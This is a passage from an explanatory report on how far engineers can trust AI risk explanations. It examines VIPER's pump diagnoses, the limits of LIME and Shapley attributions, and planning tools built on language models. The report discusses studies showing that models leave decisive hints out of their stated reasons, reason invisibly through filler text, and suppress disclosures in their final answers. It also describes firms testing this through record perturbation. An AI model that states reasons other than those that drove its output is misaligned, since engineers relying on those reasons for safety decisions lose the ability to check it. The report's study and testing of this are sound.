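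The engineer's best check may be the inlet pressure, which is not an input to the models. Fouling usually raises it, and staff at Salem measure it by hand. Reading it would probably do more to settle a two-to-one vote than studying the attributions. Vibration might also help, but the sensors were too new for the 2023 team to use their data in training.

The confidence figures need checking too. VIPER separately tests whether the current readings resemble the training data, and in all four cases the test indicated that they did not. Two models still reported 100% confidence about the healthy pump. Walker and colleagues suspect the test itself may be at fault. Engineers will learn to ignore the test if it warns about every pump.

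A 2023 experiment suggests that the underlying problem is real. Walker and colleagues trained four models on records with a differential temperature below 15°F to predict a motor temperature, then tested them on 972 records above that threshold. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The random forest's range contained it 43% of the time for the test records closest to the training data and 4% for the farthest.

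### When the pump is simply off

VIPER also shows each reading over time alongside the plant's operating log. In 2024 Walker and colleagues noted that a large change may come from a planned action, such as turning a pump off, rather than a failing component. They gave no worked example, so the one that follows is invented.

At 14:00 the motor current falls from 242 amps to zero, and the motor cools over the next few hours. A model trained mostly on running pumps reports a fault and lists low motor current as the main driver. That driver is faithful to the model's calculation, and it is true of the pump, since the current is zero. But the log entry for 13:58 reads "Pump stopped for screen cleaning." The list of drivers omits the stop, which explains the reading, and an engineer who checks the log can dismiss the flag within a minute.

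The engineer should still check the order of events, because operators also stop pumps that are failing. If the bearing had been heating up since noon, the 13:58 entry would explain the fall in current but not the earlier rise in temperature. The engineer should also check the log for the neighbouring pumps. When one pump stops, the waterboxes still running probably take on more heat, so the differential temperature at a healthy pump could rise as it would at a fouled one.

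Like the permits on Piper Alpha, the log is limited to what somebody wrote down. Salem's data system separately records whether each pump is running. Showing that status beside every diagnosis would catch the simplest cases even if nobody had updated the log.

### How LIME arrives at a driver

For a pump, LIME fits its linear formula to altered copies of the readings, which might show a cooler bearing or a higher current. It gives the most weight to the copies closest to the real readings.

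The random forest's driver includes a temperature range of 90.56 to 107.91°F. LIME's standard software sorts each reading into bands, by default four with equal numbers of training records, and tests what happens when a reading leaves its band. If VIPER uses this default, the two temperatures are the edges of a band in the data, not limits set by the pump's manufacturer, and the random forest's answer may not change at those temperatures.

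The 2023 report itself seems to make this mistake when it calls 46.52 to 258.61 amps an acceptable range for the motor current. A range that wide looks more like a band in the data than an operating limit. A small change in a reading near the edge of a band can also change the stated reason. Another VIPER screen with a diffuser diagnosis shows a bearing at 107.77°F. If the same bands apply, a rise of 0.2°F would put that bearing in a different band, though the pump would hardly have changed.

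### How Shapley values divide a score

VIPER can also use SHAP, which is based on values that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a risk rating, SHAP divides the difference between the score and a baseline among the factors.

Suppose a planning tool gives a lift over a new slab these scores:

| Factors present | Score |
|---|---|
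| Neither | 10 |
| Young concrete only | 20 |
| Crane lifts only | 15 |
| Both | 55 |

The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If the young concrete comes first, it adds 10 points and the crane lifts then add 35. If the crane lifts come first, they add 5 points and the young concrete then adds 40. The Shapley value is therefore (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 for the young concrete and (35 + 5) / 2 = 20 for the crane lifts. The two values sum to the full 45 points above the baseline.

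For *n* factors, the general formula for factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. Twenty factors have over a million combinations, so software usually samples the combinations or uses shortcuts.

Once the concrete has hardened, the score would fall from 55 to 15, a drop of 40 points. An engineer who sees "young concrete: 25" might expect it to fall only to 30. The two factors together add 30 points more than the sum of what they add separately. The Shapley calculation assigns 15 of those points to each factor, but all 30 are lost if either factor disappears.

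In this example the attribution understates the benefit of the remedy, but it can also overstate it. Three different models could all produce the values 25 and 20:

| Model | Neither | Young concrete only | Crane lifts only | Both | Change if the concrete hardens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 15 | 55 | −40 |
| B | 10 | 35 | 30 | 55 | −25 |
| C | 10 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

This small example proves that Shapley values cannot show what would happen if the site waited for the concrete. In model C, the site could lose a day waiting and still have the same score. A tool can check this by running the model again without the factor, and it should show the result beside any remedy it suggests. The result is still only the model's prediction and isn't evidence that the remedy will make the site safer.

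Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the model's output and for which the attributions of a sum of models equal the sum of each model's attributions. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the prediction. Attributions may still be useful in practice, but they can't guarantee an answer on their own. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly.

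### Why two attributions of one rating can differ

LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction even when both are calculated correctly. For model A with both factors present, suppose LIME uses all four combinations but divides a copy's weight by four for each factor removed. The best-fitting linear formula gives 34 points to the young concrete and 29 to the crane lifts. If LIME weights the combinations equally, it gives 25 and 20, the same as the Shapley values. An engineer comparing the two tools might conclude that the concrete is much more dangerous according to one of them, when only the weighting differs.

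The baseline matters just as much. Suppose a model adds 5 points for every degree that the river water warms, and the water warms by 16°F. That contributes +20 points compared with a year-round average of 12°F, +5 compared with a June average of 15°F, and −10 compared with an average of 18°F for fouled pumps. Each figure is correct for its baseline, so the driver should include the baseline, as in "+5 compared with a normal June".

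Correlated readings are harder to deal with. Walker and colleagues show that in one VIPER example, the temperatures of the bearing and the stator, the fixed part of the motor, rise and fall together. If LIME or SHAP changes one without the other, it can create a combination, such as a cool bearing and a hot stator, that the plant may never have recorded. The model still makes a prediction from those readings, but the 2023 temperature experiment suggests that the prediction may be of little use.

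Some versions of SHAP avoid impossible combinations of readings by filling in a missing reading with values that usually accompany the others, but they can then credit a reading that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses only the bearing temperature, and a hot bearing raises the score from 10 to 30. Versions that fill in missing readings without regard to the others give all 20 points to the bearing. If hot bearings are rare and the stator is always hot when the bearing is, versions that take the other readings into account give about 10 points to each. The first attribution is more faithful to the model, while the second also reflects what each reading indicates about the motor. Engineers would often find it clearer to see the two readings combined into one driver, "motor running hot".

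### The case for attributions

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, showed that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for dividing a prediction among its inputs. For example, the shares must add up to the whole, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes to rely on it more. This is a good defence of the mathematics, and defenders of SHAP can reply that the examples above use it to answer the wrong question. But an engineer deciding whether to postpone a lift does want to know what the remedy would do, so a tool that shows shares of a score needs a label explaining that they are not forecasts.

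Attributions can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. A developer who looks at many VIPER diagnoses might notice that the random forest's reasons for a diffuser fault all come from the same three weeks. This seems to be the best use of attributions, because the developer is looking for clues and can test each one before acting.

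VIPER's developers argue, more practically, that nobody has to rely on the attributions alone. Walker and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" approach, in which the trends and past data let an engineer reach an independent conclusion. The diffuser case partly supports them, since the past data showed that something was wrong. But the panels use the same sensors as the models, so they can't reveal a faulty sensor as well as a separate measurement could.

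Another common defence is that complicated models are more accurate, so it is worth accepting imperfect explanations to get better predictions. In 2023, Walker and colleagues tested whether complicated models are more accurate by comparing six kinds of model for detecting fouling. On randomly selected test records, a decision tree and the neural network were both in the leading group, and the linear model was only slightly worse. The tree was probably fairly small, because it could not split any group with less than a tenth of the training records. An interpretable model like Con Edison's might therefore detect waterbox fouling nearly as well as a complicated one. Distinguishing fouling from a diffuser fault may be harder, but 502 records are not much to train a complicated model on either.

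### What the user studies measured

In an experiment with the first version of VIPER's screen, from 2022, participants were more likely to trust the model once they could check its recommendation against other information, according to Walker and colleagues. The 2023 and 2024 reports describe three later studies:

| Study | Participants | Procedure | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2023 | 32 attendees, probably none of them the intended users | Saw a reduced version and answered five questions | 27 agreed that it showed enough information to trust the recommendation |
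| Utility event, 2024 | Up to 24 employees per question | Watched a demonstration of two to five minutes | 17 of 22 answers said that nothing on the screen was unnecessary |
| Usability study, 2024 | Seven people with some experience of or exposure to nuclear maintenance | Explored the screens for up to an hour while a researcher operated them | Average ease of use was 5.2 out of 7 |

None of these three later studies measured whether VIPER helped anyone make a correct maintenance decision. In the usability study, six of the seven participants could state the model's current diagnosis, which tests whether the screen is legible. Participants also rated their mental workload and situational awareness, but these ratings were their own impressions.

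In the conference survey, 28 of the 32 people said the explanation panel made them more comfortable with the recommendation, but other answers were less favourable. Only 11 said they would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithms, and only seven would trust the model over their own conclusion. Walker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, provided the application gave them enough information. They base this on a correlation of 0.60 between two of the answers. The survey had no comparison group that saw the diagnosis without the explanation, and it is not known whether the comfort people reported was justified.

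At the utility event, two people each asked for differential pressure and vibration data. These requests are more useful than most of the ratings because these data might help distinguish a clogged waterbox from a damaged pump.

Most participants in the usability study said they used the table of attributions to verify the diagnosis, which Walker and colleagues took as a sign that the table was working as intended. But an attribution describes how the model reached its answer and can't confirm that the answer is right, so the engineer needs to check the pump to verify a diagnosis. In the second split case, for example, the two models that were wrong also had a plausible main factor, the differential temperature.

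The 2023 report proposed a study in which each participant would decide whether to perform or delay maintenance in 12 scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The researchers planned to record accuracy and speed, but their main measure would be participants' confidence. In 2024 Walker and colleagues still described the effect on decisions as an open question. Experiments in other fields have measured whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, and VIPER's developers could adapt those designs by including scenarios in which the diagnosis is wrong.

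### A language model describes the screen

In 2024 the team added language models to VIPER so that users could ask questions about the screen, the plant and its maintenance records. CogVLM2, an open model that can process images, described VIPER's main screen. It correctly reported the diagnosis, the confidence and most of the readings. But it expanded "DT", the label for differential temperature, as "decision tree", and in another test as "digital thermometer". It also described a panel that did not exist, and it missed the line marking the current reading on the historical chart, which an engineer needs to see.

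The same model described a LIME chart and correctly identified motor current as the main reason for a "healthy" diagnosis. However, it called bearing temperature the most important sign of an unhealthy pump, then said the same of stator temperature in the next sentence. According to the report's closing summary, the model interpreted all areas and plots correctly, but the report's detailed results contradict this.

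Other tests used maintenance records. When asked whether staff had to report a fish in the trash racks, a language model replied that the Atlantic sturgeon was not endangered and so not reportable, although the question hadn't mentioned sturgeon. The answer came from records from 2010, but in 2012 the US government listed the population that includes Delaware River sturgeon as endangered. The model did warn that its information went only to 2011 and advised the user to ask a supervisor. Walker and colleagues present this as an example of a reliable answer because the retrieved records support it, but an answer that matches the records can still be wrong, as with the clean inspection reports at Memphis.

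VIPER tries to catch errors with an automatic checker, which splits an answer into individual claims and looks for support in a reference text. In one test, the models produced 15 answers about differences between the cooling systems at Salem and Hope Creek. The checker passed nine of them, but human reviewers judged only five of those nine to be correct. VIPER shades supported sentences green and neutral ones yellow, and leaves contradicted ones unshaded. Marking contradictions in red would be safer, since a hurried reader may assume that unshaded text is fine.

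The models in these tests are at least two years old. Current ones would probably avoid many of the mistakes in reading charts, but that would not make the underlying attributions more reliable. A fluent description of a LIME chart still depends on LIME's bands and settings, and the tests did not examine whether users understood those limits. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper from the laboratory, considers measuring a language model's uncertainty useful but warns that a model can be very certain of an inaccurate answer.

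### A bridge study without a bridge to check

VIPER's developers knew which faults the pumps had because they matched the readings to the plants' work orders. A recent study of bridge construction, *A Multi-Level Explainable AI Framework for Risk Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification* (Admane and Admane, 2026), had a weaker basis. It used a dataset from Kaggle, a website where people share data for machine learning. The dataset has 20 variables, including crack width, humidity, labour hours and accident count, and the model predicts an overall risk level. Admane and Admane do not say whether the records come from real bridges or a simulation, or who assigned the risk levels and how.

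One of the 20 inputs is a "safety risk score". If whoever built the dataset used that score to set the risk level, the model may have learned little more than the formula linking the two. Its reported accuracy of 95% would then not measure its ability to recognise danger on a site. The main finding, that safety factors contribute most to the predicted risk, would also be unsurprising.

The drivers are also hard to check because the framework compresses the variables in each of five groups into a summary feature before making a prediction. Crack width, vibration, load capacity and percentage complete become one "structural" number, and SHAP assigns an attribution to that number. An engineer can't measure this number as they would a crack, and the attribution doesn't show whether the crack or the vibration raised it. The framework could have applied SHAP to the original variables instead, although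 correlated inputs would still have been a problem.

Admane and Admane checked the SHAP results against the importance ranking from one of the two models in their ensemble and against earlier research on bridge risk. Agreement with the ranking is weak evidence because SHAP was applied to an ensemble that included the same model. Agreement with earlier research shows that the explanation is plausible, but a wrong prediction can also have a plausible explanation. They did not compare the explanations with accidents, inspections or engineers' findings at any site.

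The study reports that higher values of the safety feature raise the predicted risk, but one of its tables gives that feature a correlation of −0.17 with risk. A nonlinear model could produce both results, but the study does not discuss the difference. Another table gives the main model a score of 0.22 for ranking high-risk cases above low-risk ones, where random guessing would score 0.5. The 0.22 is probably a misprint, since an earlier table gives the same number as the model's prediction error. The study also calls its uncertainty estimates well calibrated but does not report the calibration score it had said it would use.

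Admane and Admane acknowledge that the framework needs testing on data from actual projects. Testing the explanations would require cases in which engineers later established, without using the model, what was wrong. The test would measure how often the listed drivers included the real problem, and how often the tool gave equally convincing drivers for a bridge where nothing was wrong.

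## Planning tools built on language models: reasons written as text

VIPER's language models described attributions that other software had calculated. In a planning tool, a language model may write both the rating and the reasons, with no separate calculation behind either. The sentence "the concrete will be only 20 hours old when the pallets arrive" could be a quotation from the pour record, an attribution put into words, or an argument that the model composed. An engineer could trace different things from the sentence in each case, even though the wording is the same.

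### What the products show beside a flag

Products that point to a document are the easiest to check. In Thibault's *‘Trust but verify’* (2026), the chief information officer of Novo Construction describes a tool that compares packages of drawings. If the tool reports that a beam has moved between two versions, the engineer can open both sheets and look. He also describes time savings, but these are a customer's own account and don't show how many changes the tool missed. ENR's *Trunk Tools Launches Cortex AI Platform to Interpret Construction Drawings* covers a product that interprets drawings as well as comparing them. An interpretation is harder to check unless the tool cites the sheet and the note it relied on.

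The start-up Enlaye predicts risks such as delays and construction errors. According to ENR's *AI-Powered Construction Risk Analysis Platform Enlaye Raises $5 Million*, its platform uses the customer's project data and a set of similar past projects, analyses how activities could conflict, and recommends ways to avoid the conflicts. This description comes from coverage of a June 2026 funding round, not from a test of the product. If a flag is based on two clashing schedule lines, the engineer can call both crews, but if it is based on a resemblance to past projects, the engineer needs to know which projects and what they have in common.

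In *What drives risk similarity across construction projects?*, Erfani and Naghdi (2026) used a GPT model to compare more than 3,500 entries in the risk registers of 72 transport projects. A project's location, contract arrangements and way of documenting risks explained similarity better than its size or type did. They conclude that lessons transfer between projects with a similar context. But two registers may also look alike because the same office reused its standard phrases, so when a tool gives the reason "similar to six projects that ran into trouble", the similarity might reflect a shared template.

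Some engineers probably use a general chatbot instead of a planning product. Thibault (2026), in *Contractors worry about ‘shadow AI’ use by employees*, reports a survey by the law firm Jones Walker, which warns that workers put bid and scheduling data at risk by entering them into AI tools their employers have not approved. An engineer who pastes in a schedule and asks for the risks may get only prose. The employer may also have no record of what the engineer pasted, so nobody can later check the answer against its input.

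Independent tests of the reasons these products give are hard to find, but estimates of savings from AI are more common. *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026) reports a calculation by the contractor Suffolk and MIT that six uses of AI together could cut project costs by 17–20% and schedules by 22–25%. Actual use seems less settled. Kenny Ingram, an executive at the software company IFS, said in *‘Not being used to reduce labour’* (Quirke, 2026) that a year earlier construction companies had no clear vision of how they would use AI. In a demonstration, a buyer can learn more by clicking on each reason to see whether it opens a dated document, a schedule line, a score or nothing.

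### Three designs and what an engineer can trace

In the first design, the software copies fields from the project record into a sentence: "Pour finished Wednesday 12:00 (pour record 41); loading planned Thursday 08:00 (schedule line 212)." The engineer can trace both times to their source and notice if one is out of date. If a visible rule calculates the rating from the same fields, the engineer can trace the rating too. But if a language model chose which fields to quote after the tool had produced the rating, the quotations may be accurate without having affected the rating.

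A second design puts a numerical attribution into words, such as "young concrete contributed most to this rating". If the tool also displays the number, the engineer can check the sentence against it and catch a bad translation. Putting the number into words doesn't remove its limits, and the engineer still can't use it to predict what a remedy would do.

In the third design, the language model reads the schedule, the site diary and the inspection sheets, then writes both the "high" rating and the reasons for it. The engineer can check any fact mentioned in the reasons, but cannot trace the rating back to those facts because no rule or number connects them.

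Products can mix these designs on one screen. A sentence the model composed may look like a quotation if it links to the pour record. The link shows that the record exists and perhaps that it supports the sentence, but not that the record affected the rating.

### Why a composed reason may be unfaithful

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. If it writes the rating "high" first, it then gives reasons that fit both that rating and the project record. Suppose a foreman's angry diary entry about the block supplier changed the rating from "medium" to "high". The model can still leave out the diary and cite young concrete, which is a more convincing reason.

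Asking the model to reason before it gives a rating helps only partly, because the model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 study, let models produce meaningless filler text before answering. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from about 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the improvement came from calculation that a reader could not see.

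### Experiments that plant a hint

Researchers can measure how often models leave a real influence on their answers out of their stated reasons. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers look for any mention of the hint in the model's text. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers could sway language models without appearing in their explanations, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

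In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models but counted every question that contained a hint, whether or not the model followed the hint.

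In the newest study, *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told 11 leading models, including GPT-5.5, to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer relied on. They then removed the user's suggestion and asked the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as decisive if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in the four runs without it.

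| Study | Models | Text checked for the hint | How often it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 25%; 39% |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | Reasoning | 40–90%, depending on the model |
| Young | The same 12 | Final answer, by keyword search | About 29% on average |
| Mehta | 11 models | Response, including questions where the model ignored the hint | 21% |
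| Zhou and colleagues | 11 leading models | Closing line of the answer | 1–31% for nine models; 55% and 71% for the other two |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young found a mention rate of about 75% for DeepSeek R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, a different standard for what counts as a mention, and updates to the model. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three ways of detecting a mention to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 13 percentage points.

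The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is too large to explain that way. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models Young tested, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but none of the final answers did. A planning tool that displays only a short final answer would hide most of the model's disclosures.

The two models with the highest rates in Zhou and colleagues' test were not clearly more faithful. GPT-5 mini listed the suggestion as a reason in 71% of the cases where it was decisive and 65% of those where it was not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. A planning tool that behaved like GPT-5 mini would list "concrete 20 hours old" almost as often when the concrete made no difference to the rating as when it was decisive.

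A planning tool usually gets its information by searching project files, and models seem less likely to disclose the influence of search results than of what users tell them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a file search. When the clue came from the search, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it had tailored its answer, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary, and a site diary is much closer to raw notes than to a summary.

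Telling the model to disclose everything is an unreliable remedy. When Mehta told models to report any hints, they always reported those that were present, but they also reported hints in 68% of questions that contained none. Gema and colleagues instructed 15 models to name every source, which narrowed the gap between messages and file searches in seven models and widened it in four.

Training works better. Zhou and colleagues removed the information, corrected the closing line of the models' answers to match what happened, and trained four open models on their own corrected answers. The trained models scored 0.85 to 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with at most 0.66 for the 11 leading models. One trained model still got about one statement in six wrong. A vendor could try the same method with altered project records.

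These experiments used exam questions and questions about users' opinions, so their rates may not carry over to a slab. A hint that names the answer is also unusually easy to use without mentioning it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found that most of the 11 models tested rarely used a hint without mentioning it when using it required a difficult calculation. A model's written reasoning might therefore show more sign of a maturity calculation than of a diary remark that the job is safe.

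Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text can omit a hint and still be an accurate, though shortened, account of the reasoning. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. This is a fair criticism of treating the rates as measures of dishonesty, but an engineer who relies on a shortened list that omits the decisive factor will still inspect the wrong things.

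### A test that an engineering firm can run

A firm can use its own project records instead of exam questions, changing one field in a copy to see how the tool responds. For the invented slab, the tester moves the pour from noon on Wednesday to 8 a.m. on Monday, which raises the curing time at loading from 20 hours to 72. The tester must make the same change in the pour record, the schedule and the site diary. If the diary still describes a pour on Wednesday, the tool may rightly keep the rating high because the records conflict.

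Next, the tester restores the original record and changes an irrelevant detail, such as the purchase-order number for the pallets. For the third change, the tester imitates the hint experiments by adding a line to the diary: "Project manager is happy with this one."

| Change | Rating | Reasons | What the outcome proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing time, 20 to 72 hours | Falls | "Young concrete" disappears | The rating depended on curing time, and the reasons correctly reported it |
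| Curing time, 20 to 72 hours | Falls | Did not mention the concrete before or after | The rating depended on a factor that the reasons left out |
| Curing time, 20 to 72 hours | Stays high | "Young concrete" disappears | The reasons follow the record, but this rating did not need young concrete |
| Curing time, 20 to 72 hours | Stays high | Still give 20 hours | The text does not follow the current record |
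| Order number | Stays high | Stay the same | The tool passed this one check; other irrelevant fields might still affect it |
| Order number | Changes | Stay the same | An irrelevant field affects the rating, and the reasons hide it |
| Order number | Stays high | Change | The reasons are unstable, so the engineer should not rely on one version |
| Manager's remark | Falls | Do not mention the remark | Someone's opinion lowered the rating without appearing in the reasons |

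An unchanged rating is the easiest result to misread. In the points formula for the slab, moving the crew lowered the score but left the label at "high", so the tester should compare scores as well as labels if the tool provides them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies the same caution to a 2023 test that inserts a random adjective into a text. If the model's answer changes, its new explanation should contain the inserted word, but if the answer stays the same, the test provides no evidence about the explanation.

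Language models can also give different answers to identical input, so one run before and one after the change are not enough. Suppose a tool ignores curing time and rates the slab "high" or "medium" at random, with equal probability. After one "high" on the original record, there is a 31% chance that at most one of four runs on the changed record will also be "high", which would meet Zhou and colleagues' threshold. If the tester instead runs each version ten times and requires at least eight "high" ratings before the change and at most two after it, the same tool passes only about 0.3% of the time. Testing the original record and three changed versions this way takes 40 runs for one flag.

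The firm can also test whether the reasons help people predict what the tool will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats this as the main sign of a faithful explanation. One group of engineers sees only the original rating, another also sees the reasons, and both predict the tool's output for the changed record. If the second group predicts no better over a few dozen cases, the reasons probably contain little usable information about the tool.

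A quicker variation is to ask the tool what change would lower the rating to "low", then enter exactly that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten open-weight models this way, by having them edit a text to reverse their own answer. It also measured how small the edit was. Size matters on a site too, because "Wait until Saturday, replace the props and cancel the crane" might well lower the rating but wouldn't show which of the three changes mattered.

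Passing the test proves nothing about the slab, since the 72 hours exist only in the test copy. The result applies only to the version tested, so the firm should repeat the test if the vendor switches to another language model. A buyer who can't edit the records should ask the vendor to make the changes during the demonstration.

### How well language models find hazards

Faithful reasons would still be of little use if the model overlooked the hazard. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026) tested models on images of construction scenes. When describing the hazards, Kimi-K2.5 made a major error in 304 of 1,114 cases (27%), and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct did so in 495 (44%). In about 71% of its major errors, the smaller model missed a hazard, often stating generically that the scene was safe. In a separate task, models frequently reported hazards in scenes that had none.

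If a tool made major errors as often as Kimi-K2.5 did on photographs, it would get about 11 activities badly wrong in a weekly plan of 40. The rate for plans could be higher or lower, because a photograph shows an unguarded edge directly, while a plan may only imply it. Newer models would probably do better on both.

Other research has used accident reports. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 and other models classified such reports, and notes that models struggle to identify site-specific details. Hazards are also easier to identify from accident reports than from plans, because people who write the reports know what went wrong and usually describe it, while a plan can't include a hazard that nobody has noticed.

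Error rates for real construction plans are much harder to find. A contractor could estimate them by taking schedules and method statements from finished projects, removing everything written after work began, and asking the model to list the hazards. Engineers who know what happened on those projects would count the hazards it missed and the ones it invented. The sample should include near misses and also projects that went well, because otherwise a model that calls everything dangerous would get a perfect score.

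### Whether an unfaithful reason is still worth checking

Defenders of composed reasons can reply that an engineer cares about the site, not about how a model works. Suppose a language model reads the weather forecast and the drawing of the temporary supports, and writes that the ground under the timber pads may thaw before the loading. The points formula could not have produced that reason, because it has no data on the ground. If the engineer checks and finds soft ground, the warning was valuable even if that reason played no part in the model's "high" rating.

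This reply seems right for finding hazards. Someone who confirms a dangerous condition should act on it, whatever prompted the inspection. False reasons use up time, but many engineers would accept several wasted checks to find one thawing pad.

The reply fails when the engineer wants to dismiss a flag. Disproving all three drivers in the points formula brings the score to zero and removes the basis for the flag. But an engineer can disprove every reason in a composed list and still miss the real basis, perhaps a diary note about a cracked prop, because the list didn't mention it. So before dismissing the flag, the engineer has to make the same inspection as if the list had given no reasons. Low ratings have the same problem, because "recent inspection, mild weather" may be true and still not be why the model rated the work as safe.

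A planning tool can keep the benefit and avoid much of this problem by separating the two jobs. The language model finds the pour time and links to its source, and a visible formula calculates the rating. Any other concerns the model raises go in a separate list headed "also check", which does not affect the rating. An engineer who disproves an item on that list can cross it off, but can't use the error as a reason to dismiss the flag.

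## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Developers add reasons to a risk rating partly so that engineers can catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested this idea mostly outside engineering, by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they reject the wrong advice. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews such experiments and argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not let people do this.

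### The verifiability argument

In this argument, a person receives a program's recommendation on one case, perhaps with an explanation, and then decides. The aim is for the person and program together to do better than either alone. Someone who always follows the program can do no better than the program, so the person has to recognise when its advice on a particular case is wrong. An explanation helps with this if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

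If a program reports that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the program draws the path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a program that answers "Ulm" when asked for Einstein's birthplace can highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives the answer. But highlighting works badly for a film review. A program that wrongly calls a review positive may highlight the opening praise for the special effects, and the reader has to read on to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

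If a drawn path crosses a wall, it shows that this route fails, but the maze may still have another exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to answer it.

Explanations that don't let people verify the advice can mislead them in two ways. Wrong advice may come with a believable reason, as with the film review. Right advice may come with a wrong reason, and a person who rejects the reason may reject the advice too. In the slab case, an engineer who finds the missing inspection sheet might dismiss the flag even though the concrete is still too weak.

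Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people check the program's answer in five, and in all five the person and program together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, where people did as well with just the program's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The five tasks also tend to have definite answers, which may have helped in other ways.

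They argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. This is true of a maze, because a valid path proves the answer however the program found it. The argument is less convincing for a risk rating, because three drivers listed as reasons can all be true without proving that "high" is correct.

### Two errors with different costs

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting right advice. With a planning tool, the harm from each error also depends on the rating. Accepting a wrong "low" or rejecting a correct "high" can put people under a failing slab. Accepting a wrong "high" wastes a day's work, and stopping work that the tool correctly rated "low" also loses only time.

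Researchers can count these errors because they know the right answers, but a site engineer usually can't, since most slabs survive a bad decision. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in which two borrowers submit identical loan applications, and one repays while the other defaults. They propose judging a decision by whether the program was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time. For the slab, this means judging an override by the evidence available at six o'clock.

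### Explanations that mainly persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school logic questions. They chose questions on which an AI program was about as accurate as people, so participants would gain little by blindly following it. Some participants saw the program's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

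On the beer reviews, the program alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the program's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw its main reasons were right 88% of the time. The explanations helped when the program was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern, but the book reviews did not, perhaps because most people could spot the program's mistakes there without help.

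Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group followed right advice more often (77% against 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% against 44%).

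Overall accuracy still rose, from 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. Per 100 cars, the fuller display prevented about 7.2 wrongly rejected assessments and added 2.0 wrongly accepted ones. If these figures held for a risk tool, the display would do net harm whenever accepting a wrong rating was more than 3.6 times as harmful as overriding a right one, which is almost certainly the case when a slab is wrongly rated "low". The increase in wrong acceptances is less certain than the drop in wrong rejections, but there is no evidence in the results that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

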